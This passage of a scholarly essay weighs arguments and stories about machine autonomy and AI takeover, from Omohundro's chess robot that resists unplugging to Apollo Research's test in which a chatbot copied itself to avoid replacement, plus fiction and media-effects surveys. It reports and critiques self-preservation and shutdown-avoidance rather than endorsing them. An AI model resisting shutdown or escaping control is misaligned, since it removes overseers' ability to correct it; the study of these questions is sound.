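His writing encourages the reading that Johnson and Verdicchio object to. He asks readers to imagine being unplugged "from the chess robot's point of view" and compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath. His paper's press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, compared the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film. The calculation about the plug does not depend on these comparisons, but someone who read only the press release could easily think it did.

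### What it means for a machine to have a goal

Johnson and Verdicchio challenge the fourth premise, that the machine has the means to act, when they ask who gave the chess robot its knife. They also object that Omohundro uses "self-protection", "drive" and "goal" as if these words meant the same thing for a computer as for a person. They may well be right that the meanings differ, but Omohundro can define a goal by behaviour alone. In his 2008 talk he calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and he says he does not care whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers. This usage is ordinary in computer science. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a program that ranks possible outcomes and turns a steering wheel to avoid crossing a lane marking, and acknowledges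 that agency in this sense is narrower than in psychology. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* likewise treats a machine's purpose as "operational" rather than metaphysical.

Under a behavioural definition, a machine has the goal of winning at chess if it reliably finds ways to win and finds new ones when something blocks the old ones. If a machine stops someone from unplugging it, the effect on that person is the same whether or not the machine is protecting itself in the human sense.

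This definition is so broad that very simple things satisfy it or nearly do. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees and turns the heating back on when someone opens a window, but it will never try to stop an electrician from disconnecting it, because nothing in it represents the electrician or the possibility of being off tomorrow. The argument applies only to a machine that can predict how being switched off would affect its goal and can act on that prediction.

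Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises this objection to the chess example. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space. More computing power lets it search more moves, but guarding a plug is not a move in chess. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, and it explains why nobody fears that they will resist being unplugged, even though they can beat any human player. Omohundro's robot is different because it plans actions in the world. A software agent that can type commands into a computer is also different, because some commands affect whether the agent keeps running. How far the argument applies therefore depends on what a given system can represent and do, which we can't tell just from knowing that it has a goal.

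### Intelligence without a desire to dominate

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the best-known version of a different objection in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They think the fear of a takeover comes from confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. The confusion is understandable, they say, because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank and mates. But intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and does not produce a wish to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve this way and so did not need one.

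LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight one another for access to females. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than intelligence, and remark that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. According to Business Insider, LeCun later repeated the point to the Financial Times and called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous".

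LeCun and Zador's argument is a good answer to the fear of a machine that wants to rule. They argue against the idea of power-hungry robots that decide "of their own volition" to take over the world, such as HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*. Someone who believes that any sufficiently clever machine will become ambitious has made the mistake they describe.

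LeCun and Zador's argument that machines lack instincts of their own doesn't answer Omohundro, who never assumed that a robot would be ambitious. They write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue that a brilliant machine might pursue a worthless goal, while LeCun and Zador use nearly the same idea to argue that it will pursue ours. A machine's lack of instincts is reassuring only if people can say exactly what they want, because otherwise the trouble comes from the goal they gave it. LeCun and Zador's conclusion that robots "will remain under our command" therefore needs evidence that designers can specify goals well enough, or correct them in time, and their example of elephants doesn't provide it.

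AI's lack of a survival instinct also matters less than it seems to. Omohundro says his reasoning applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, bacteria and insect hives. A company has no instincts, but it may fight its own closure in court. The comparison is imperfect because the company's employees have instincts and depend on their salaries, but its resistance can outlast any particular employee's wish to save it.

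### Whether the machine would keep its goal

The argument also assumes that an advanced machine would keep the goal it started with. Bostrom argues that an agent judges every option by its present goal, and that it would do less for that goal if it later had a different one. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and rejects it because it separates a machine's goals from its beliefs about the world. He thinks that goals depend on beliefs.

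A machine's beliefs determine what its goal means. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks what a superintelligent paper-clip maker would count as a paper clip. If it used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip paper, to make more objects of that shape, it would have to decide whether those objects were still paper clips. If it decided they were not, it would have a reason to stop long before that point. Defining the goal in exact technical terms would only postpone the problem, because those terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. For example, someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what the order could mean.

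Beliefs also determine whether the goal seems worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is worth pursuing only if it serves some value. It would then adopt whatever goals followed from the values it recognised, as people do when they give up a career because they have come to see life differently. He expects such a machine to revise its goal under any of the four main philosophical accounts of where values come from, including Kant's.

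Totschnig's argument about meaning is persuasive. Bostrom, in a later book that Totschnig quotes, allows that an AI might go through something like a scientific revolution and find that its earlier ideas about value were confused. Totschnig's argument about whether the goal seems worth pursuing is harder to accept, because an agent can understand a standard without following it. A swindler may know exactly why fraud is wrong. Bostrom says that even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would want to act on them, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack the ability to grasp them. Neither philosopher can test his view on the kind of machine they are discussing.

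If Totschnig is right, people have less reason to fear a paper-clip maker, but they also couldn't count on a superhuman AI to stay obedient. The machine would be autonomous in the philosopher's sense of giving itself its own law, and nobody could predict what that law would be or whether it would include respect for people. This worry does depend on human-like autonomy, but it doesn't come from confusing the two senses of the word, because Totschnig carefully distinguishes them and argues that a future machine could be autonomous in the stronger sense.

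Totschnig also says that writers on AI risk "maquinamorphize" it, because they picture a future general intelligence as a present-day program that blindly carries out its task. This reverses the critics' charge that people who fear AI imagine it as a person. Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist who discussed Totschnig's paper, suspects that the whole debate has become a search for the right human self-image to project onto future machines, and he wonders whether that search is sensible.

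### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

Recent public statements often mix the instrumental argument with talk of desire. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025 about a chatbot that learned its operators were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. In his view the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down", and such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo's researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that the company no longer wanted that goal and was shutting the chatbot down for that reason.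 The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself.

The transcripts undermine the claim that the chatbot wanted to live, as a person does. They are less damaging to the instrumental argument that a system with an important enough goal will avoid shutdown in order to achieve it. But they also support that argument only weakly, because the researchers supplied both the single-minded goal and the method of escape. The experiment does not show how often a system would try to avoid shutdown under ordinary instructions.

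When Quanta asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he gave the instrumental argument instead of comparing the model to people. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is almost exactly Omohundro's reasoning, and it does not depend on the chatbot wanting anything in the way people do.

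Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects this argument. A person asked to get a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can interfere. She thinks the argument presents an assumption about intelligence as a fact. Bostrom has a partial reply. A person who fetches coffee has many other goals, and seizing resources would take far more effort than the coffee is worth. He grants that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent when they are hard to get, or when rivals already hold them. But if further effort has no downside for the agent, even a modest goal can keep it working indefinitely. A machine told to make 32 paper clips could go on checking forever that it had really made 32. Mitchell's example is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system seeks power, but it leaves open what a system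 with one overriding goal and easy access to resources would do.

She also thinks people believe that chatbots want to survive because chatbots use language so well. Nobody worries that Sora, a video generator, will resist shutdown to finish a clip, because Sora doesn't talk to anyone. Her explanation is close to the framing claim, but she attributes the belief to the machine's fluency rather than to the word "autonomous".

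Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, objects to Hinton on different grounds. He works in a tradition that takes the living cell as its model of autonomy. A cell produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it must keep letting in nutrients without falling apart. What it does matters to it because it could die. For Di Paolo, a machine would care about surviving only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on the world outside. A language model has no such body, since what it writes has no effect on whether it continues to exist. On his view, a machine could not arrive at survival as a subgoal of some other goal, because survival would come first for anything that really cared.

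Di Paolo makes a good case that today's systems don't care whether they go on existing, but Hinton's subgoal, like the chess robot's, doesn't require them to care. A system may keep itself running because it calculates that this will help it reach its goal, and engineers will find it just as hard to switch off as if it cared. Di Paolo's truly autonomous machine might even be less of a threat, because it would be a poor servant to begin with. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

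Quanta's essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. The essay appeared in April 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents. Hinton, Mitchell and Di Paolo are only three researchers, so their statements do not show how opinion divides across the field. Mitchell worries more about fake information and misplaced trust than about machines seeking power. But she told Quanta that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

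## Stories of made servants that rebel

Poets imagined artificial servants more than two thousand years before engineers called any machine autonomous, and the oldest of these servants obeyed. Servants that rebel appeared later. They turn on people for very different reasons, and in several of the best-known stories the machine has no will of its own.

### From Aristotle's shuttle to Butler's machines

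In the fourth century BC, Aristotle explained in *Politics* why a household needs slaves. He wrote that some instruments are lifeless, like a ship's rudder, and others are living, like the lookout or a slave. If every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and shuttles could weave unguided, masters would not need slaves. His examples were the statues of Daedalus and the god Hephaestus's tripods, which in Homer enter the gods' assembly of their own accord. Homer calls the tripods *automatos*, acting by itself, which is a different word from *autonomos*, used by Sophocles' chorus to describe Antigone. Aristotle's imaginary tools work unsupervised but still do what their owners want. He saw a danger in human slaves, because he thought master and slave were the reverse of friends where slavery rested only on law and force, but he mentioned no such danger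 from the tools.

The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure brought to life by a rabbi, gets out of hand. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, retell the best-known version, in which Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a golem in the late sixteenth century to protect the Jews of the ghetto from attacks. The golem does this well, and the rabbi deactivates it every Sabbath. In most versions, he forgets once, the golem starts to become a monster, and someone has to destroy it. Nothing in this outline gives the golem a grievance or a wish to be free, and the trouble starts with a missed shutdown, so the story is closer to an industrial accident than to a slave revolt.

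In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature that can think and feel, not a servant, and then abandons it in horror. Barthelmess and Furbach point out that the creature is not violent at first and that, unlike in several famous films, no error in its making explains its violence. It wants company, and turns on Victor in revenge because nobody accepts it as a social being and he will not make it a mate. The fear of a takeover comes from Victor, who refuses to make the mate because the pair might have children, and "a race of devils" might make humanity's existence "precarious and full of terror".

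Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machinery, and it includes the treatise that argued for the ban. The argument is that if conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and machines have come so far in the last thousand, machines could change far more if the world lasts another twenty million, so it is safer to forbid them further progress now. The machines are dangerous in this argument only because they improve. They have no will or plans of their own, and nobody has mistreated them.

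Butler had tried out the idea in 1863 in a New Zealand newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". He recalled that he soon wrote a second article treating machines "from a different point of view", and this second view led him to a theory he later called quite sound. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited the novel's warning when he said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

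### The robots of *R.U.R.*

Karel Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. According to an online introduction to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921. In the play, a factory makes robots from an artificial living paste rather than metal, and spins their nerves in a mill. In the English stage version (Capek, 1923), the general manager, Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that an engineer went through human anatomy and left out whatever did not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Each robot costs $150, including clothes, and replaces two and a half men.

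These first robots have "no will of their own", as one of the managers puts it, and no fear of death. When Helena refuses to believe that Domin's typist, Sulla, is a robot, he offers to have Sulla cut open to prove it. Sulla agrees, and she knows what would happen to her in the dissecting room: "I should cease to move." She fits LeCun and Zador's description of a machine that is intelligent but has no survival instinct.

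In Capek's play, a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the robot to the stamping mill. Domin calls it "a flaw in the works", while Helena thinks it is the soul, or perhaps "a sort of revolt". Their dispute over whether the same behaviour shows a fault or a will is the disagreement behind the framing claim.

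Helena then persuades Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, to make some robots more human, because she believes they couldn't hate people if they were a little more like them. When Domin finds out, he answers that nobody can hate man more than man. Gall alters a few hundred robots, mainly by increasing what he calls their irritability. One of them, Radius, smashes the statues in the drawing room and refuses to work. "I don't want a master," he tells Helena. He wants to be a master himself, and when she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he says he wants to be master over people. He complains that humans only give orders although robots are stronger and more skilful, but he doesn't complain of cruelty. Gall pricks Radius's hand, threatens him with the mill, hears his heart flutter and decides that he is hardly a robot any longer.

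So far, autonomy means escape from servitude, and within one conversation it becomes a wish to dominate. But Capek's characters offer several other explanations for the revolt. As the robots surround the house, Gall blames his own experiment, since the robots he changed have "ceased to be machines". Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones and dismisses the experiment as irrelevant. He blames the number of robots, which nobody in the company chose because "it's the demand that controls the output". Alquist, the builder, blames everyone's selfishness and pursuit of profit.

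The events of the preceding ten years support Busman and Alquist at least as much as they support Gall. When American workers smashed the robots that had replaced them, people gave the robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens, and Helena assumes their commander ordered it. Universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more. Gall says nobody has the courage to demand a complete stop, because people find it too convenient to have robots do their work. Johnson and Verdicchio's motto, "follow the humans", is a good guide to most of this plot.

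After the revolt the robots no longer take orders from anyone, but it is hard to call them self-governing, because they have copied both their work and their idea of power from their former owners. Their manifesto orders them to kill all mankind, spare the factories and then go back to work, because "work must not be stopped". A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for everything they have made. All of this is for future robots, which they cannot make because Helena burned the formula. When Alquist, the last human alive, asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius tells him to read history and says that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings". The play shows a more hopeful kind of independence at the end, when a robot named Primus refuses to let Alquist experiment on the robot woman he loves.

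### Asimov's laws and the films

Isaac Asimov called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex". According to Barthelmess and Furbach, his dislike of the standard plot in which a robot's creation ends in destruction led him to publish his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. Asimov's robots protect themselves because their makers require it, whereas Omohundro's chess robot does so because that helps it win.

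In Asimov's fiction, the public still fears and distrusts robots despite the laws and everything manufacturers do to reassure people, which sometimes includes hiding the truth. Barthelmess and Furbach object that the laws themselves suggest that robots are dangerous, since the makers of robots apparently need protection from them. They also prefer to call the plot the "Golem" pattern. Shelley's novel supports their view, since her creature becomes violent because he is rejected, and a rule about obeying orders could hardly have made him safe.

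Other writers imagined obedient machines taking over. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They therefore stop people from doing anything that carries even a slight risk of injury, and use medicine to make them content with having nothing to do. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer takes control of the world because its makers gave it the goal of preventing war. The machines in both stories take control without wanting freedom. Omohundro and Bostrom later worried about this kind of goal, which leaves out much of what people care about.

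HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), belongs partly with these machines, though LeCun and Zador cite him as an example of a power-hungry robot. He concludes that the crew's willingness to shut him down endangers the mission, and he kills most of them. This may illustrate the instrumental argument, that a machine will resist being shut down in order to complete its task, or HAL may be having a breakdown, perhaps caused by the strain of keeping secrets from the crew. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), becomes intelligent, judges all people to be a threat and decides to exterminate them, though no one has enslaved or insulted it. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world and live off their bodies' energy after a war, and the human rebels don't know which side struck first. One program, Agent Smith, says he must get free because he wants to escape his job of policing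 the simulation.

These stories therefore don't share a single idea of machine autonomy. *R.U.R.* could lead readers to expect an intelligent servant to resent its master, while *Erewhon* and "With Folded Hands" could lead them to fear machines that feel no resentment. Most of the stories were also written before the public commonly called cars and software autonomous, so people didn't need that word to imagine a takeover.

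### Loyal machines

Some artefacts in classical myth have minds but threaten no one. As well as tripods, Homer gave Hephaestus golden handmaids who look like real young women, have "sense and reason", a voice and the learning of the gods, and do whatever he tells them. Galatea, the statue Pygmalion carved, comes to life in answer to a prayer, lives with him and bears him a son.

Eighteenth-century audiences admired automata that could write letters, draw pictures or play music. The most famous was the Mechanical Turk, a chess player that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770 and that impressed Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. It was a fake, but nobody exposed it for more than fifty years. Barthelmess and Furbach find no hint that the makers of such devices feared them. This is fairly weak evidence about everyone else, because makers had good reason to be proud of their work and a figure that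 can only play a tune is not very alarming. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's tale "The Sandman", from the same tradition, a young man falls in love with an automaton called Olimpia. The danger comes from his mistaken belief that the machine has a mind, not from anything it does to him.

Friendly machines remained in fiction after stories of rebellious ones became popular. In some of Asimov's stories, the supercomputer Multivac governs the world, mostly for people's good and without their resenting it. Japan's Astro Boy is a heroic robot child. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is perhaps the most useful case for testing whether the idea of autonomy drives the fear, because its computer, Mike, becomes conscious, chooses a side and helps the Moon's prisoners win their freedom. He has a will of his own and is the hero's best friend. But Heinlein destroys Mike's personality near the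 end, so the people of the newly free Moon don't have to live with such a powerful computer.

### Why the plot recurs

One explanation links the fear to slavery. The World Economic Forum's *Are we expecting automation to give us modern day slaves?* traces a story of masters and slaves from Hephaestus's handmaids to today's digital assistants. It quotes a 1950s advertisement that promised readers "personal slaves" by 1965 and told them not to be alarmed, because the slaves would be robots. The essay argues that people think of servitude as incompatible with having a mind, so if they believe engineers are building minds to be servants, they will expect a rebellion.

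*R.U.R.* fits this explanation closely, since Domin dreamed of an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". But the explanation accounts for little about Skynet, and even less about Butler's machines. The essay's evidence is what playwrights and advertisers wrote, and none of it connects the stories to memories of a real slave revolt. Aristotle, who lived among slaves, thought of self-working tools as a way to do without them, and the advertiser expected the word "slave" to sell robots.

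Barthelmess and Furbach prefer a religious hypothesis, in which people who try to be like God by creating life deserve punishment. They cite the serpent's promise in Genesis, the Tower of Babel and the Greek stories of Prometheus and Niobe. Capek's characters talk this way too. Domin says that the inventor of the robots wanted to prove that God was no longer necessary, and Helena's nurse, Nana, calls new inventions an offence to the Lord. But the people who eat the forbidden fruit and build the tower rival God without creating life, and Aphrodite rewards Pygmalion by bringing his statue to life. Barthelmess and Furbach also suggest the industrial revolution as a cause, when English workers smashed weaving machines and the authorities executed some of the workers. Those workers feared losing their livelihoods to machines, so their history explains why people might hate machines but not why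 they would fear being ruled by them.

Another explanation is that a monster can stand for desires and impulses that people reject in themselves. Tlili (2025) argues this in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies a cultural theory of monsters to AI. On this view, the fear of losing control to machines reflects doubts about human independence and judgement. This is a persuasive reading of *R.U.R.*, where the robots' worst qualities are human ones, as Radius's advice to read history shows. But it is too flexible as a general explanation. Tlili uses the same idea to explain people's worry that they lack the skill to use AI and their discomfort at biased algorithms, and almost any fear of AI could be explained this way as a fear of the self. The paper interprets culture and doesn't test what audiences feel.

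In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent proposes a psychological mechanism for this fear. People expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, but they expect a person to get up from the couch because of what that person wants. Deep down, she argues, they regard minds and matter as entirely separate. A thinking machine violates this expectation because it is plainly an object but seems to act on information. In her account, people keep the expectation and credit the machine with an immaterial mind and agency. This mixture of mind and matter frightens them, and they project their fear onto the machine as a wish to rebel.

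Berent's account is the closest of the four to the framing claim, and it could explain why similar tales appear in societies without factories. She cites extensive psychological testing of the first step, the intuitive separation of mind from matter. She relies on the stories themselves for the later steps, from that intuition to fear and from fear to an imagined revolt, but the stories are less uniform than she suggests. She writes that the golem "predictably" rebelled, though in the Prague version its maker forgot to deactivate it. Homer's metal handmaids have minds, as imagined robots do, but nobody in the *Iliad* fears them. Something else must determine whether such a mixture seems menacing or charming. Berent adds that her account does not prove a robot rebellion impossible.

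Writers may also reuse the plot because it is dramatic. Bostrom describes a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot, and a machine that only does its job, such as a dishwasher, does not make one. HAL's murders may partly reflect this bias, since the director may have wanted most of the crew dead partly to tie up loose ends. If writers choose rebellion for its drama, the number of rebel machines in fiction is a poor measure of how much people feared them.

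By 1921 a theatregoer in Prague could watch servants without a will acquire one and kill their makers. We can't tell from the texts whether the play made that theatregoer afraid of machines or whether the fear was already there. We can't infer it from the author's intentions either. Capek complained that Shaw, Chesterton and other critics paid too much attention to the robots, when he was, as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him, "much more interested in men". Individual readers have reacted in opposite ways to similar plots. Elon Musk has said that Harlan Ellison's story of a vengeful supercomputer, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", gives him nightmares. Tim Berners-Lee has named Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone network comes to life and takes control, as one of his inspirations for creating the World Wide Web.

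## Whether films, news and culture make people afraid

Many writers assume that films and news reports make people afraid of machines. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of European and American newspapers, starts from the premise that the media's portrayal of AI "directly impacts" how audiences think of it. Ed Finn argued in the New York Times that killer-robot stories are a dangerous way to think about AI, because stories influence the decisions people make about it. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young replied in Good Authority that both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons assume they know how the public reacts to such stories, though hardly anyone had checked.

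If stories and news cause the fear, people who see more robot films should be more afraid, and people in countries with friendlier robot stories should be less afraid. Alarming news coverage should also come before public alarm.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to rate each one for its relevance to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. The workers also marked which hopes and concerns from a list each paragraph expressed. One listed concern was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples. The share of AI articles that voiced this concern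 more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

The rise starts from very few articles. The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because most of the concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted one as present if a single worker had marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the marked paragraphs did express it. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph would have removed the false labels but missed 41% of the genuine ones. If the labels for loss of control were equally reliable, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Mistakes spread evenly over the years would not create a rise, but there were so few articles in the 1980s that a handful of misread paragraphs could make the increase noticeably larger or smaller than the reported "more than triple".

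Across the thirty years, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

Coverage of AI, both hopeful and fearful, rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. To illustrate the fear, Fast and Horvitz quote, among others, a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control, and a 2015 article explaining what worried Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In these cases the journalists were reporting a fear that scientists and businessmen already had, though they may well have spread it to readers.

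The paper's coverage of AI also followed other events. It shrank after funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed in 1987, and chess became a typical topic in the late 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Science fiction was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, well before the surge in coverage, though articles about AI's role in fiction became more common over the whole period.

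Editors may also print more about a worry because their readers already have it. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and used it to find mentions of loss of control in Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The trend on Reddit resembled the one in the newspaper. They take this as some evidence that the newspaper reflects wider attitudes, which is reasonable, but the similarity doesn't show whether the coverage or the attitudes changed first. Newspaper readers and Reddit users could both have been reacting to the same advances and warnings.

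### AI as the subject of the sentence

The framing claim is about how people describe machines, so the wording of news reports matters as well as the number of alarming reports. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) contrasts "AI creates content" with the less human-like "AI is used to create content", which allows for the possibility that a person is using the AI.

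Recent counts of such language in the news seem to contradict one another. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that expressions such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of articles centred on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, present the models as agents. But researchers at Iowa State University found much less such language when they searched news stories for verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Their search covered more than 20 billion words from 20 countries, according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. News From The States reported that two of the researchers, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, were surprised that journalists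 did not typically describe AI in human terms.

The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. A sentence can make AI the actor without giving it a mind. The same study that found agents in 45.5% of its language-model articles found explicitly mental language in only 8.8% of them, or 0.8% of all the AI articles it examined. Mackiewicz and Aune searched for mental verbs and then read them in context, where even "learns" did not always imply that the technology was like a person. "AI said" is also a convenient way to attribute text that came from a chatbot. The researchers who noticed its spread said they had measured words normally used for humans, not whether journalists believed that AI resembles a human.

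News reports therefore often suggest that AI acts by itself, but they seldom say that it wants or understands anything. This gives limited support to part (a) of the framing claim, that people understand machine autonomy as human-like self-rule. The news could give readers the idea of a machine that works unsupervised, but they would mostly have to imagine for themselves that it has a will. A few vivid phrases may still influence readers disproportionately. The Iowa State team raised this as a question for future research, according to SciTechDaily.

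*An Alien in the Newsroom* scores headlines for "AI anxiety" based on how far they present AI as an alien thing that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The score describes the headlines, not their effect on readers, who may skip a high-scoring headline or find it silly. Measuring that effect would require a study of readers.

### Do people who watch robot films fear robots more?

The University of Delaware reported that in a March 2020 survey of 1,900 American adults, 67% of those who frequently watched science fiction thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. If the genre mainly made people afraid, one would expect frequent viewers to be less supportive.

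But the survey doesn't show that science fiction makes people keener on AI either, because people choose what they watch. To take invented numbers, suppose that 70% of technology enthusiasts and 50% of everyone else want more AI, whatever they watch. If enthusiasts make up 85% of frequent viewers, then 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 = 67% of frequent viewers will want more AI. If they make up 25% of non-viewers, then 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55% of non-viewers will. This reproduces the survey's whole gap, even though films affect no one in the example. Self-selection could equally hide some fear caused by films, if the viewers were unusually fond of technology to begin with.

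Older people are a useful group to study because engineers hope to build robots that care for them. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 Americans with an average age of 66 about robot films. Those who recalled more of these films were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled robots that looked human or aroused sympathy also had more positive attitudes toward robots. If people feared machines mainly because they imagined them as human, one would expect those who recalled human-looking robots to have more negative attitudes.

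The study's design limits what it can show, because everyone in the sample remembered at least one robot film. According to Penn State, participants could list up to three films, and 160 of them named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. Those numbers add up to the full sample of 379, so the study only compares people who recalled one film with people who recalled two or three. Low anxiety may also be the cause of the recall rather than its result, since someone who likes robots probably pays more attention to them on screen and finds it easier to name three films years later.

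Sundar has also reported that older people are comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers but less inclined to use ones that make their own decisions. According to Penn State, he said they worry about "the potential loss of control over social order to robots", and his team suggested that the media might be partly responsible. This could be right if particular films make older people anxious, but it is hard to reconcile with the survey of film memories if it means that robot films in general do.

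News may affect people differently from fiction because they expect it to be true. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about how they thought about AI. Some described it as social progress and others as a Pandora's box, and people who followed technology news were more likely to mention each of these. People who read about AI seem to pick up both hopeful and fearful ways of talking about it, which fits the mixture that Fast and Horvitz found in the newspaper.

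### Giving people a story

An experiment removes self-selection, because the researcher decides who sees what. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015), 75 people met the Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some a factual leaflet about the robot, and some nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did.

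The background to this experiment is the uncanny valley, an idea that the Japanese robot designer Masahiro Mori put forward in 1970. People like a robot more as it looks more human, until it looks nearly human and they suddenly find it disturbing. One explanation is that such a robot belongs neither with people nor with things. Another is that it reminds people of death, as a corpse or a zombie does. Neither explanation depends on what the robot might decide to do. In Mara and Appel's data, the story reduced eeriness by making the robot seem more human, perhaps enough to move it past the nearly human stage that disturbs people. Eeriness is different from fear of a takeover, though, and someone who likes a robot might still not want it to run the power grid.

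In a longer experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comparable film about time travel with no robots. Afterwards the students said how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their principles and whether they would use one.

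Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of care robots, by a full point on a five-point scale. They were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Because the sample was small, the true effect on willingness could plausibly be anything from a decrease of about a third of a point to an increase of two-thirds. The results were almost the same two weeks later.

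The researchers nevertheless report an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 points, each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a personal connection to the robots, and each point of connection went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.30, which is statistically significant. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, not clarity or personal connection, so students who already liked the idea of care robots might have scored higher on both. Appel and his co-authors suggest that a clearer picture of a technology may also put some people off, which could explain why the overall effect was so small. They add that a film in which the machine is a dangerous product of human pride might have had worse effects. An experiment with such a film would be especially useful, because *Robot and Frank* is much less menacing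 than films like *The Terminator*.

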